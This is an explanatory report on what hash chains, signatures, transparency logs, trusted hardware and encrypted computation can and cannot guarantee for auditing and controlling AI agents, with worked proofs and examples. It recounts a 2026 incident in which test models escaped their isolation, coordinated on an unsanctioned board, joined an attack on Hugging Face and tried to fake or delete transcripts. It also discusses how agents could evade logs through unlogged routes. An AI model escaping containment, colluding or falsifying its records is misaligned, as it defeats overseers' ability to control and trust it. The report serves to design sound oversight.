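# Cryptographic isolation and immutable ledgers as safety mechanisms for AI systems: what cryptography guarantees and what it does not

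## The proposals, the cryptographic tools they use and the adversaries they face

Cryptographic safety mechanisms for AI use hashes, digital signatures, tamper-evident logs, protected hardware or encrypted computation to audit or control what an AI system does. Most current proposals concern agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as email, code execution or payments. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results to the model and usually logs what happened.

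That arrangement is awkward for anyone who later has to rely on the log, and logging is becoming a legal requirement. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The duty applies from December 2027 for the uses in one annex of the Act and from August 2028 for the products in another. Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about an agent. Researchers, vendors and independent inventors have proposed cryptographic designs to fill this gap, and some claim their designs would do much more than improve records.

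The safety value of such a design depends on what it guarantees and under which assumptions, and on whether the guarantee limits the AI system's actions or only protects a record or a computation from tampering.

### What proponents claim

The most modest proposals concern records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call and writes a structured entry for it. The entry holds the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects, along with the origin of the context, the code and any delegated authority. Each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before, and at intervals the recorder publishes a 32-byte summary on a public blockchain. In tests, the full system added a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it caught every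 edit, deletion, reordering and forked history that the researchers staged. Publishing the summaries for 100,000 events cost $2.30. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but the paper explicitly does not aim to guarantee that all events do.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an AI agent calls should keep the record of its actions, rather than the agent or the company running it. When an agent calls a service, such as a bank's payment interface, the service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The agent and the company never hold the signing key, so they cannot forge receipts.

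People who put the signature check before the action make bolder claims. The vendor of VERIDACT sells a checkpoint that blocks every payment, database change or other agent action unless it carries a token signed with a key held on a physical device at the customer's site. VERIDACT's *AI cannot act without authority* calls this boundary "a mathematical constraint, not a policy setting" and describes unauthorized execution as "architecturally impossible". *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion platform, proposes a similar "safety fuse". The model may run anywhere, but a separate "authority plane" under local control holds the keys needed to release its outputs. This is meant to make it "technically impossible" for an output to take effect without a valid chain of authority for that specific execution.

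Das (2026) sets out a more careful version in *Computation Is Not Authority*, an individual submission, with patents pending, to the internet standards body IETF. A proposed action has no effect until protected hardware approves it and a second checkpoint, at the point where the action would take effect, then verifies that the approval covers that exact action and destination. Das states that the document specifies no alignment technique. Das also tells implementers to close alternate paths, since an agent blocked from making a call directly may reach the same result through a shell or a browser.

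The mathematics behind these claims guarantees only that nobody can feasibly produce a valid token without the private key. Whether every route to the bank runs through the checkpoint depends on the customer's network, and whether the tokens go to the right actions depends on whoever wrote the policy. VERIDACT also offers cryptographic proof that a blocked transaction never occurred, but a signature can show only that the checkpoint recorded a refusal, not that the money didn't leave by another route.

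Two academic designs go further. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) presents Aegis, which seals a written policy into an agent at start-up and checks every output against it. Each cycle also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. According to Mazzocchetti, this proves that the agent "could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to". The same paper states that people specify the policy in advance, and it disclaims any solution to machine ethics in the broad sense. The claim is therefore that the agent could not have broken the sealed policy, which is different from acting ethically. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule-checking module between an AI system and critical equipment such as a car's brakes. It describes the mechanism as "computationally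 infeasible to break, even for future AI", under a stated threat model and standard cryptographic assumptions.

A third line of work hides or shields the computation. In 2010 Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, suggested running a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasoning that an AI run this way, well away from the private key, has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". *FHE Can't Save Us*, another LessWrong post, grants that the cryptographic version of an AI box makes containment "mathematically enforceable", but argues against the approach because of the computation it requires and the centralisation of power that success would bring. Protected hardware, a related but more affordable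 approach that companies can buy now, keeps the computation private from the machine's owner.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody has found a feasible way to construct two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. So if a file's hash today matches the hash someone recorded last year, the file is the same, byte for byte.

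A hash depends on the exact bytes of a record, so two systems that write down the same event with the fields in a different order will get different hashes. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats the choice of one canonical format as a matter of security. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it, and the hash carries no information about who did.

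A digital signature links a message to a person or machine that holds a private key. The signer uses this key to turn the message into a signature and publishes a matching public key, which anybody can use to check that the message and signature belong together. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not who that was. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which ties an agent's model weights to a signing key on a public blockchain, acknowledges that a human operator with the key can act as the agent. A receipt, which is a signed statement that a particular action took place, is therefore only as trustworthy as its signer.

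A hash chain applies hashing to a whole log. Take an agent's log with three entries:

- m₁: opened the file contract.pdf
- m₂: emailed contract.pdf to a journalist
- m₃: marked the task as finished

The log starts from a fixed value h₀, such as 32 zero bytes, and stores each entry m_i with a hash h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i), where the hash function H takes both items together as input. The first three hashes are h₁ = H(h₀, m₁), h₂ = H(h₁, m₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, m₃). Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so h₃ is a fingerprint of all three entries.

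Now someone changes the second entry to m₂′, "emailed contract.pdf to the client's lawyer". The result of verification depends on how thorough the editor was.

| What the editor does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Changes m₂ and nothing else | H(h₁, m₂′) differs from the stored h₂, so the check fails at the second entry |
| Changes m₂ and replaces h₂ with h₂′ = H(h₁, m₂′) | The second entry passes, but H(h₂′, m₃) differs from the stored h₃, so the check fails at the third |
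| Changes m₂ and recomputes both h₂ and h₃ | All three entries pass; only a copy of the old h₃ kept elsewhere exposes the change |
| Deletes the third entry with its hash | The remaining two entries pass; again only an outside copy of h₃ exposes the loss |

In the first two cases, the verifier learns that the log has changed and roughly where. The original wording is lost unless somebody kept a copy, and the hashes don't show who changed it. People tend to forget the last two cases when they call a hash-chained log tamper-proof. A hash chain gives no protection against someone who can rewrite all of it.

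Signing h₃ stops an editor who lacks the key, but not the log's keeper, who has it. The usual remedy is a checkpoint, in which the keeper gives the latest hash to another party before there is any reason to lie. Zhao constructs a case in which an agent's signed log verifies, but without an independent checkpoint nobody can rule out that the operator rewrote the chain from the start. After a checkpoint, the keeper can rewrite only later entries without detection, so frequent checkpoints keep the exposed part of the log short.

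### Merkle trees, public logs and blockchains

To check an early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, a verifier must recompute every hash in between, which can mean nearly a million hashes in a log of a million entries. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the software supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. The verifier uses the entry and these hashes to recompute the root, then compares the result with a root obtained earlier.

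A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) has 20 levels of pairing, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes. Doubling the log adds one hash. The Agent Flight Recorder builds one tree per batch of events and then chains the batches. If M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, the published value is R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1)), where ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next published value exposes the gap.

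A transparency log is a public append-only log built on such a tree. Outsiders can check that an entry is included and that the current tree extends an earlier one without rewriting it. A dishonest log keeper can still show different histories to different visitors. Some logs therefore have independent witnesses co-sign each root, so that visitors can check whether they are seeing the same tree.

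A blockchain replaces a ledger's single keeper with many computers, which hold copies of the ledger and follow a common protocol to agree on each new block of entries. Each block contains the hash of the one before. Proposals for agents usually put hashes on a blockchain rather than the log itself, because of cost and privacy. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, and for two firms with an agreed auditor, a transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

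The blockchain then establishes that a certain hash existed no later than a certain time. Brömme adds that even the order of the hashes can mislead, because fees, batching and network delays affect which transaction arrives first. The word "immutable" in "immutable ledger" applies to what somebody chose to enter, not to the events themselves.

### Protected hardware and encrypted computation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is processor hardware that shields a running program from the machine's owner and operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes one on a current AI server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host system never holds, and it detects tampering with that memory. It also produces an attestation, a signed measurement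 of the software the TEE loaded at launch. A remote customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's root key before sending any data.

The performance overhead of this protection has become low. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured language models answering queries, and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight chips. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent. They assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead, so these figures are not evidence that it does.

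Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software should perform a particular action, a distinction Das makes explicitly. A TEE can also be confused with a sandbox. A sandbox limits what the program inside it can reach, while a TEE mainly limits what the outside can do to the program. An agent inside a flawless TEE with an open internet connection can email anyone, and the encryption will hide its plans from the machine's owner.

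Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) keeps data encrypted while an ordinary computer processes them, so it does not depend on a shielded chip. Only the holder of the private key can read the result. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties each receive a share of the secret inputs and compute jointly on the shares. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* explains a three-party scheme in which any two shares together reveal the secret, but one share alone reveals nothing, however much computing power its holder has.

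### A confidential file in the wrong inbox

In the earlier example, an agent was told to send contract.pdf, a confidential file, to the client's lawyer, but emailed it to a journalist. We assume here that the log is as good as possible.

The log then has integrity, because nobody has altered an entry since the recorder hashed and signed it. It has completeness, because it contains every relevant event, including this email. It is also true, because the recipient, attachment and time it records match what happened. But the journalist has the file, so the log did not ensure behavioural safety, the property that a system's actions stay within acceptable harm. The record helps the firm afterwards, since staff can see where the file went, warn the client and withdraw the agent's access to email, but none of that makes the file secret again.

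Small changes to the story show how the other properties differ. If an employee later replaces the journalist's address in the log with the lawyer's, integrity fails, and a hash chain with an outside checkpoint reveals the change. If the agent sends the email through a route that nobody logs, completeness fails even though every remaining entry still verifies, as Zhao proves formally. If the harness writes "sent to the client's lawyer" at the moment of sending, the log contains a false entry with a valid signature.

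Financial auditors have long used part of this distinction. Zhao notes that their standards test separately whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded. Sellers of cryptographic logs are less consistent about the distinction, though researchers are often frank about it in their papers. Brömme claims that a blockchain-anchored hash establishes only existence and integrity, not authorship, authorization, truthfulness or correctness. He adds that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. In *Hearsay* (2026), an experimental study of agent logs, examiners mostly cited the agent's own words. A ledger entry can show that the agent produced those words, but not whether they are true.

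A signature check before the action would have prevented the leak if the rule allowed only the lawyer's address and the file had no other route out. But if an employee had approved a batch of outgoing emails without noticing the wrong address, the file would have leaked with a valid authorization. Zhao's version of the case distinguishes a click in the agent's own chat window from a permission recorded by an independent server and tied to the exact recipient and attachment. The server's record is much better evidence of approval, but neither record shows what the approver understood.

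### Five adversaries

A threat model is a statement of who the adversary is, what it can do and what the designers assume it cannot do. Five adversaries matter for AI systems, and a mechanism that defeats one may be useless against another.

1. An outsider, who has neither the keys nor control of the machines.
2. The operator, who runs the machines and often holds the log's signing key.
3. A compromised agent or harness, which acts under an attacker's influence or misbehaves because of a fault.
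4. Colluding record-keepers, who should check one another and instead agree on a false story.
5. A model whose own choices are harmful although nobody has tampered with anything.

Cryptography is strongest against outsiders. Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker with eight billion 128-core processors, each core testing one key per clock cycle, would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to find a 256-bit key. Their inference that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key is too strong, because the calculation assumes that the attacker can only guess. Signature schemes rely on mathematical problems whose structure allows faster attacks. Known methods recover a 256-bit key of the common elliptic-curve type in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. That is still far out of reach, but a better algorithm would lower the figure again, and nobody has proved that no such algorithm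 exists.

When the adversary is the operator, security depends on who holds which keys. Figuera assumes the operator controls the agent, its runtime, the network path and every monitoring system on the operator's side, but not the outside services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. TEEs are also meant to protect against the operator, but they rely on the manufacturer's hardware instead of outside witnesses, and researchers have broken several of them in the laboratory.

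A compromised agent or harness can corrupt a record at its source. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the agent's host at some point. They promise to protect only the entries written before then, and their system cannot ensure that later entries are true. *Hearsay* treats the harness itself as the adversary and assumes it can omit, invent or alter entries, during the run or later. To counter this, it uses a separate process, outside the harness's control, that keeps its own record of the same events.

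This adversary has already appeared in practice. Brömme recounts a 2026 incident in which models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around their isolation and reached outside systems. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence.

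Relying on second writers and witnesses introduces the risk of collusion. Figuera's scheme needs at least one honest service among those the agent calls. If all of them collude with the operator, the owner cannot detect what they jointly fabricate. Zhao's proofs likewise assume that the independent writer records accurately. In the three-party computation above, any two participants can recover the secret by combining their information. Three witnesses with the same owner may provide no more protection than one, so adding parties helps only if they are independent, which a signature cannot establish.

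The harmful model is the hardest case because every check can pass. The keys can be safe, the log complete and true, and the attested software what the developer meant to run, but the model can still misread an instruction or pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* explicitly excludes limits on behaviour from its scope and says that cryptographic identity "certifies provenance, not benignity".

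Wang and colleagues do consider this adversary, an AI that knows the full design and actively seeks catastrophe. Their argument assumes that the AI runs on physically separate hardware and cannot attack hardware directly. It depends even more on a third assumption, that people can write safety rules which, if fully enforced, keep critical systems from endangering society. They soften this assumption by letting people update the rules as risks change.

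The assumption is reasonable for some rules. A machine can check "No attachment goes to an address outside this list", and that rule would have stopped the email to the journalist. "Disclose no identifying information" is closer to what the client wants, but Zhao lists it among the rules for which even complete records of an agent's actions cannot show whether the agent complied.

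## Proofs about records: what a signed ledger can and cannot establish

A security proof for a log shows that anyone who could cheat in a specified way could also do something that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. The guarantee depends on that belief being correct, and it covers only the specified kinds of cheating. That limit matters because the easiest way to falsify an agent's log is to leave an entry out, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

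### The guarantees and their assumptions

The standard definition of a secure signature scheme lets an attacker choose any number of messages for the key holder to sign. The scheme is unforgeable if the attacker still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. This guarantee assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard and that the key stays secret. It does not restrict the key holder, who can sign anything.

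Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, built on unforgeable signatures and collision-resistant hashes to prove theorems about whole logs. Their main example was Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. They defined four ways to cheat:

- A log keeper presents two different lists of entries with the same Merkle root.
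- A log keeper proves that an entry is under a root, although the list of entries for that root does not contain it.
- A log keeper proves that a new root extends an old one, although the old list is not the beginning of the new list.
- A monitor, who is supposed to check the log, frames an honest keeper for omitting an entry that the keeper promised to include and did include.

A keeper would have to find a hash collision to do any of these things, and a monitor would have to find a collision or forge a signature to frame an honest keeper.

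Suppose two lists of the same length have the same root but differ in at least one entry. Along the path from that entry to the root in both trees, the inputs differ at the bottom and the hashes agree at the top, so at some step two different inputs must have produced the same hash. This is a collision, which nobody can feasibly find if the hash function is sound.

Dowling and colleagues write that no theoretical measure can force a certificate issuer to log a certificate, and they leave it to contracts to deal with monitors that fail to warn anyone. Their definitions attach no meaning to the entries, so they apply equally well to a log of agent actions, with the same omissions.

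Blockchains add agreement among many computers. Traditional agreement protocols tolerate F dishonest participants out of 3F + 1, or just under a third, as Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) note in *Think Global, Act Local*. They also need messages between honest participants to arrive eventually. Bitcoin and similar chains rely instead on honest participants controlling most of the computing power. If the relevant assumption fails, the agreed history can split or change.

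| Mechanism | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes | The key is secret and the underlying mathematical problem is hard |
| Hash chain with an outside copy of the latest hash | Nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries up to that point | Collisions are infeasible and the outside copy is genuine |
| Inclusion proof | This entry is in the tree with this root | Collisions are infeasible |
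| Consistency proof | The newer tree begins with every entry of the older one | Collisions are infeasible |
| Witness signatures on a root | Readers who rely on the same witnesses see the same log | Dishonest witnesses stay below a set share |
| Blockchain agreement | Honest participants accept the same entries in the same order | Dishonest participants stay below a set share of votes or computing power |

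### From dated documents to untrusted loggers

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) considers how to prove when a digital document existed, for instance to settle which of two inventors had an idea first. An inventor working on paper can use a notebook with sewn-in, numbered pages, which are hard to replace without leaving traces, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any. A service could add the date to a document's hash and sign the result, but a dishonest service could sign a false date.

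Their solution was to link each certificate to the one before. For request number n, the service signs

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n),

where t_n is the time, id_n the client, and y_n the hash of the client's document. The link L_n = (t_(n−1), id_(n−1), y_(n−1), H(L_(n−1))) carries the previous request forward. The service also tells each client who made the next request. Anybody who doubts a certificate can call that next client and check that the next certificate contains the right hash, then call the client after that, and so on.

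The service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold to back-date it, and would need hashes that clients have not yet submitted to date it forward. Haber and Stornetta conclude that the service can cheat only by fabricating an entire chain, "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

An operator who holds the signing key can rewrite an agent's log. The 1991 scheme relies on strangers who hold the neighbouring certificates, but a private agent log has only one client, the operator. If the operator recomputes and re-signs the whole chain, no outsider holds a hash that conflicts with the new version. The operator does not need to forge a signature or find a hash collision, so the rewrite contradicts none of the theorems. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta write that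 security also depends on "the reliable availability of certain hash values", which a private log lacks.

Their 1991 paper has a second scheme, which needs no central service. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator, whose output selects k clients who must all sign the date. The scheme works because the person who needs the time-stamp cannot choose these witnesses. To get a false date signed, a cheat has to find a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the clients are dishonest, this takes about ε^(−k) attempts, or 10²⁰ when a tenth are dishonest and 20 signatures are required. Even if 90 percent were dishonest, about 440 signatures would give the same protection.

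Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a different danger, in which an attacker captures a machine that has kept an accurate log until then. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method. The machine starts with a secret key A₀, shared with a trusted computer elsewhere. It authenticates entry j with key A_j, hashes A_j to get the next key, and permanently deletes A_j. An attacker who arrives later finds only the current key. Because reversing the hash is infeasible, the attacker cannot recover the old keys or alter the old entries undetected. The attacker can still delete them, but the trusted computer will detect the gap at the next contact.

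Once an attacker captures the machine, it writes whatever the attacker wants, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can change that. The shorter the interval between contacts with the trusted computer, the less an attacker can do unnoticed. Their scheme also assumes that the machine deletes its old keys. An operator who is dishonest from the start can secretly keep A₀ and regenerate every log entry since the last contact, so the scheme protects much better against outside attackers than against the machine's own operator.

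*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the logger starts out honest. It treats the logger as untrusted throughout, although the logger alone writes and signs the log. After each new event, the logger publishes a signed commitment to the whole log so far. Auditors collect these commitments and demand proofs that they are consistent about past events.

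Suppose the log held three events when an auditor last looked and holds seven now. The logger sends five hashes: one for events 1 and 2 together, one for event 3, one for event 4, one for events 5 and 6 together, and one for event 7. The auditor combines the hashes that cover events 1 to 3 and compares the result with the old root, then combines all five and compares the result with the new root. If both match, the auditor knows that events 1 to 3 have not changed, without having read any of them.

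The saving is small with seven events but large for logs of practical size. To prove that a random event belongs to a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core.

The guarantee depends on people auditing the commitments, though, because tampering with the events behind an unaudited commitment goes undiscovered. Clients must pass each commitment on to auditors as soon as they receive it, before they have any reason to collude with the logger, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

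### One log with two histories

A dishonest log keeper can deceive readers without rewriting any records, as long as the readers never compare what they were shown. In the case of the agent that emailed contract.pdf to a journalist, the operator can maintain two trees, one with the email and one without it. The operator shows the full tree to the firm's own security staff and the other to the client's auditor. Both readers can check inclusion and consistency at every visit for years, and every check will pass.

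*Think Global, Act Local* explains why no proof format can help a reader who doesn't compare logs with anyone else. The keeper performs every operation correctly on each separate log, so neither contains an error to find. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), which treats the same attack on logs of software updates, adds that the signed roots identify the culprit once two readers compare them. The auditor and the security staff would then hold two irreconcilable roots, both signed by the operator.

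Meiklejohn and colleagues use witnesses so that readers do not have to find each other. The protocol works as follows:

1. The log server sends its latest checkpoint to every witness. A checkpoint contains the root, the log's size, the time and the server's signature.
2. Each witness checks the signature and replies with the newest checkpoint it already holds.
3. The server returns a proof that the new tree extends that older one.
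4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. Otherwise, it can pass the evidence to an auditor.
5. A reader asks the witnesses for recent checkpoints, which they sign, and accepts one only if enough witnesses have signed the same one.

With 3F + 1 witnesses, of whom at most F are dishonest, "enough" means 2F + 1 signatures. For example, if there are ten witnesses and at most three are dishonest, a reader needs seven signatures. If two readers accept different checkpoints, those checkpoints have at least 14 signatures in total, so at least four of the ten witnesses signed both. Since at most three witnesses are dishonest, at least one honest witness signed both, which an honest witness does only if one checkpoint extends the other.

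A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, applies the same arithmetic to the attacker's best strategy, which is to show one tree to half of the honest witnesses and a different tree to the other half, while the dishonest witnesses sign both. With seven honest witnesses and three dishonest ones, one tree gets seven signatures (four honest and three dishonest) and the other gets six (three of each), too few for the second reader to accept it.

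With a high threshold, readers cannot update if too many witnesses are offline. With exactly 3F + 1 witnesses, progress is guaranteed only if every honest witness is always available, which Meiklejohn and colleagues consider unrealistic. They simulated networks with 12.5 to 25 percent dishonest witnesses and minimum uptimes of 85 to 99 percent. A new checkpoint reached enough witnesses in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds, nearly all of it network delay. That is fast enough for an agent log that anchors its entries every few minutes.

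Software can also implement a sound threshold rule incorrectly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a verifier that could be set to require confirmation from several independent logs. The verifier counted confirmations per entry rather than per log, so one compromised log could supply all of them.

Witnesses cannot prevent an omission attack, in which the keeper signs a promise to include an entry and then leaves it out of the tree for everyone. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used the automated prover Tamarin to determine which extra checks expose this attack. Plain Certificate Transparency can identify a dishonest certificate issuer only if the log is honest. If browsers send a monitor the certificates they received together with the log's signed promises, the monitor can identify both dishonest issuers and dishonest logs. If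 browsers share only signed roots, the monitor can detect a log that shows two different trees, but it never sees the missing certificate, so it cannot tell whether that certificate was fraudulent.

Spot checks are often sufficient. If readers audit each entry with probability p and an attacker needs n bad entries, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When readers audit 1 percent of entries, the chance of detection is 63 percent for 100 bad entries and 95 percent for 300, but only 1 percent for a single email to a journalist. Random audits therefore deter repeated fraud much better than they deter a single serious leak.

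All this still requires trust, but shifts where it is placed. Treitz found that a monitor can ignore a fraudulent certificate it receives. In Treitz's models, signed receipts from the monitor would expose this too, but the receipts are a thought experiment and nobody has proposed deploying them.

### Two worlds with identical records

Witnesses can ensure that everyone sees the same log, but a firm usually wants to claim something about its agent, for example that a person approved every external email. Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot remove certain limits on such claims.

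Zhao calls a claim auditable when its author has specified four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. For a claim that every action met a policy, the verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

The proofs use a simple model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own log. The audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A "world" is one complete history of the period, including all records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported"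 only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

By Lemma 1, if a claim is true in one world and false in another, but a sound rule reads the same records in both, the rule must return "undecidable" in both. The same records produce the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, while "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

For example, suppose the agent sends emails a and b with approval and logs both. If it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log, the log is byte for byte the same as if it had never sent c, including every hash and signature.

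Zhao derives three corollaries by constructing such pairs:

- Coverage: suppose the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong anyway. If it is true, adding the forbidden action gives a second world with the same records in which it is false.
- Authorization: suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, such as the recipient, and the independent records do not show this approval for some action. Then a twin world exists in which nobody gave it, and again no sound rule returns "supported".
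- Completeness: where the coverage condition holds, signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the submitted entries cannot justify "supported". An omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoints.

The completeness result holds however strong the cryptography is, because the two logs would be identical even with a perfect hash function. *Hearsay*, an experiment that Zhao cites, is consistent with this. In it, a hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

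### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao applies the model to a hypothetical case. A firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. A person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The firm claims that every such email the agent sent in March met this policy.

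The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It records three emails, but the gateway shows four sent from the agent's account. An auditor with only the signed log would have found nothing wrong.

The fourth email does not refute the firm's claim, however, because it is unclear who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, or someone may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, since nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. But a person may also have sent it from the same account, and the firm's claim covers only the agent. The server has no matching grant, but until another record shows who sent the email, we cannot tell whether it contradicts the claim.

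Other emails in the case have clearer outcomes:

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered on 4 March | The agent's log, the server and the gateway agree on recipient and attachment, and the server recorded a person's approval four seconds before delivery | Met the policy |
| Sent to a press address on 6 March | The agent's log and the gateway show it, but there is only a click in the agent's chat window and no grant in the server's complete log | Violated the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
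| One whose log entry names no grant | The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable |
| The fourth email at the gateway | No log entry, no grant and a shared account | Undecidable |

The press email illustrates Proposition 1. If the records show an action that the claim covers, and a complete log of grants contains none for it, then "contradicted" is correct in every world with those records. The firm's claim covers *every* email, so one counterexample is enough, whatever happened to the other records. This requires the grant log to be complete for the relevant period. The email from the lost hour also lacks a grant in every surviving record, but it may have been approved and the record lost, so the missing grant doesn't establish a violation.

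Supporting the claim is much harder, because a thousand approved emails do not rule out one more that nobody logged. The firm would need a gateway that records every external email and cannot be bypassed, and a matching grant for each delivery. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The worked case could not have met them even without the press email, because two emails remain unresolved.

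Financial auditors routinely accept samples and small errors, so an auditor might object that this standard is too strict. Zhao deliberately does not consider sampling. Tolerating some error would help with some problems, such as checking approvals for a random selection of the gateway's deliveries, but it would not help an auditor who samples from the agent's log, because an email omitted from the log cannot be selected.

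The model's assumptions about honesty are more doubtful. Real harnesses can invent entries as well as omit them, and real gateways can malfunction or be tampered with by their administrators. If the independent writer's record is wrong, an auditor relying on Proposition 1 can blame an innocent operator. The impossibility results still hold when the writer is less trustworthy, because that only makes more worlds compatible with the same records.

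### Receipts from the receiving service

A mail gateway inside the firm is independent of the agent, but perhaps not of the firm's management. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the outside service that receives the agent's request writes the record.

Each service first needs to know which owner should be able to read its receipt. An agent already presents an authorization token when it calls a service. In Sello, this token also contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer signs the whole. If an operator substitutes another key to divert the receipts, the signature fails. The service then proceeds as follows:

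1. It verifies the token and performs or refuses the requested action.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and SHA-256 hashes of the request and the response.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

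Each receipt carries a hash of the agent's token, so the owner later computes that hash and searches the log for every match. For each receipt, the owner checks that it names the right log, verifies the inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed, looks up the service's public key, verifies the signature and then decrypts the contents.

By default, a receipt holds only hashes of the request and response. If the mail service issues a receipt for contract.pdf, the owner needs a copy of the request to confirm exactly what the agent sent. Without one, the owner learns that the agent sent something and when, but cannot read the recipient from the hash. Services may add fields, and a readable recipient would be an obvious choice for email.

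Figuera also plans for stolen service keys, which a thief could use to sign false receipts dated before the theft. When Sello applies a revocation, it therefore goes by the time the log added the receipt and ignores the date inside it. Receipts logged before the revocation time remain valid, including any that the thief signed before anyone noticed the theft.

Receipts take little computation or storage. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt occupies 467 bytes, and an owner could verify 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These figures exclude network delays because Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine. A service with 1,000 calls per second would use almost half of one processor core to create receipts, which is manageable but enough to give its operator reason to consider what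 the receipts add.

Figuera states that adoption in 2026 is zero and that services have no present incentive to take part, though regulation or a link to payment could change this. Zero adoption greatly widens the first of the protocol's admitted gaps, which is that an action that calls no participating service produces no receipt. The owner therefore cannot distinguish an idle agent from one that is busy elsewhere. This is the situation in Zhao's coverage corollary, where the agent can add a forbidden action without changing any independent record. Figuera suggests that designated services could send regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that silence would be suspicious, but the operator might block those too, and the protocol does not yet include them.

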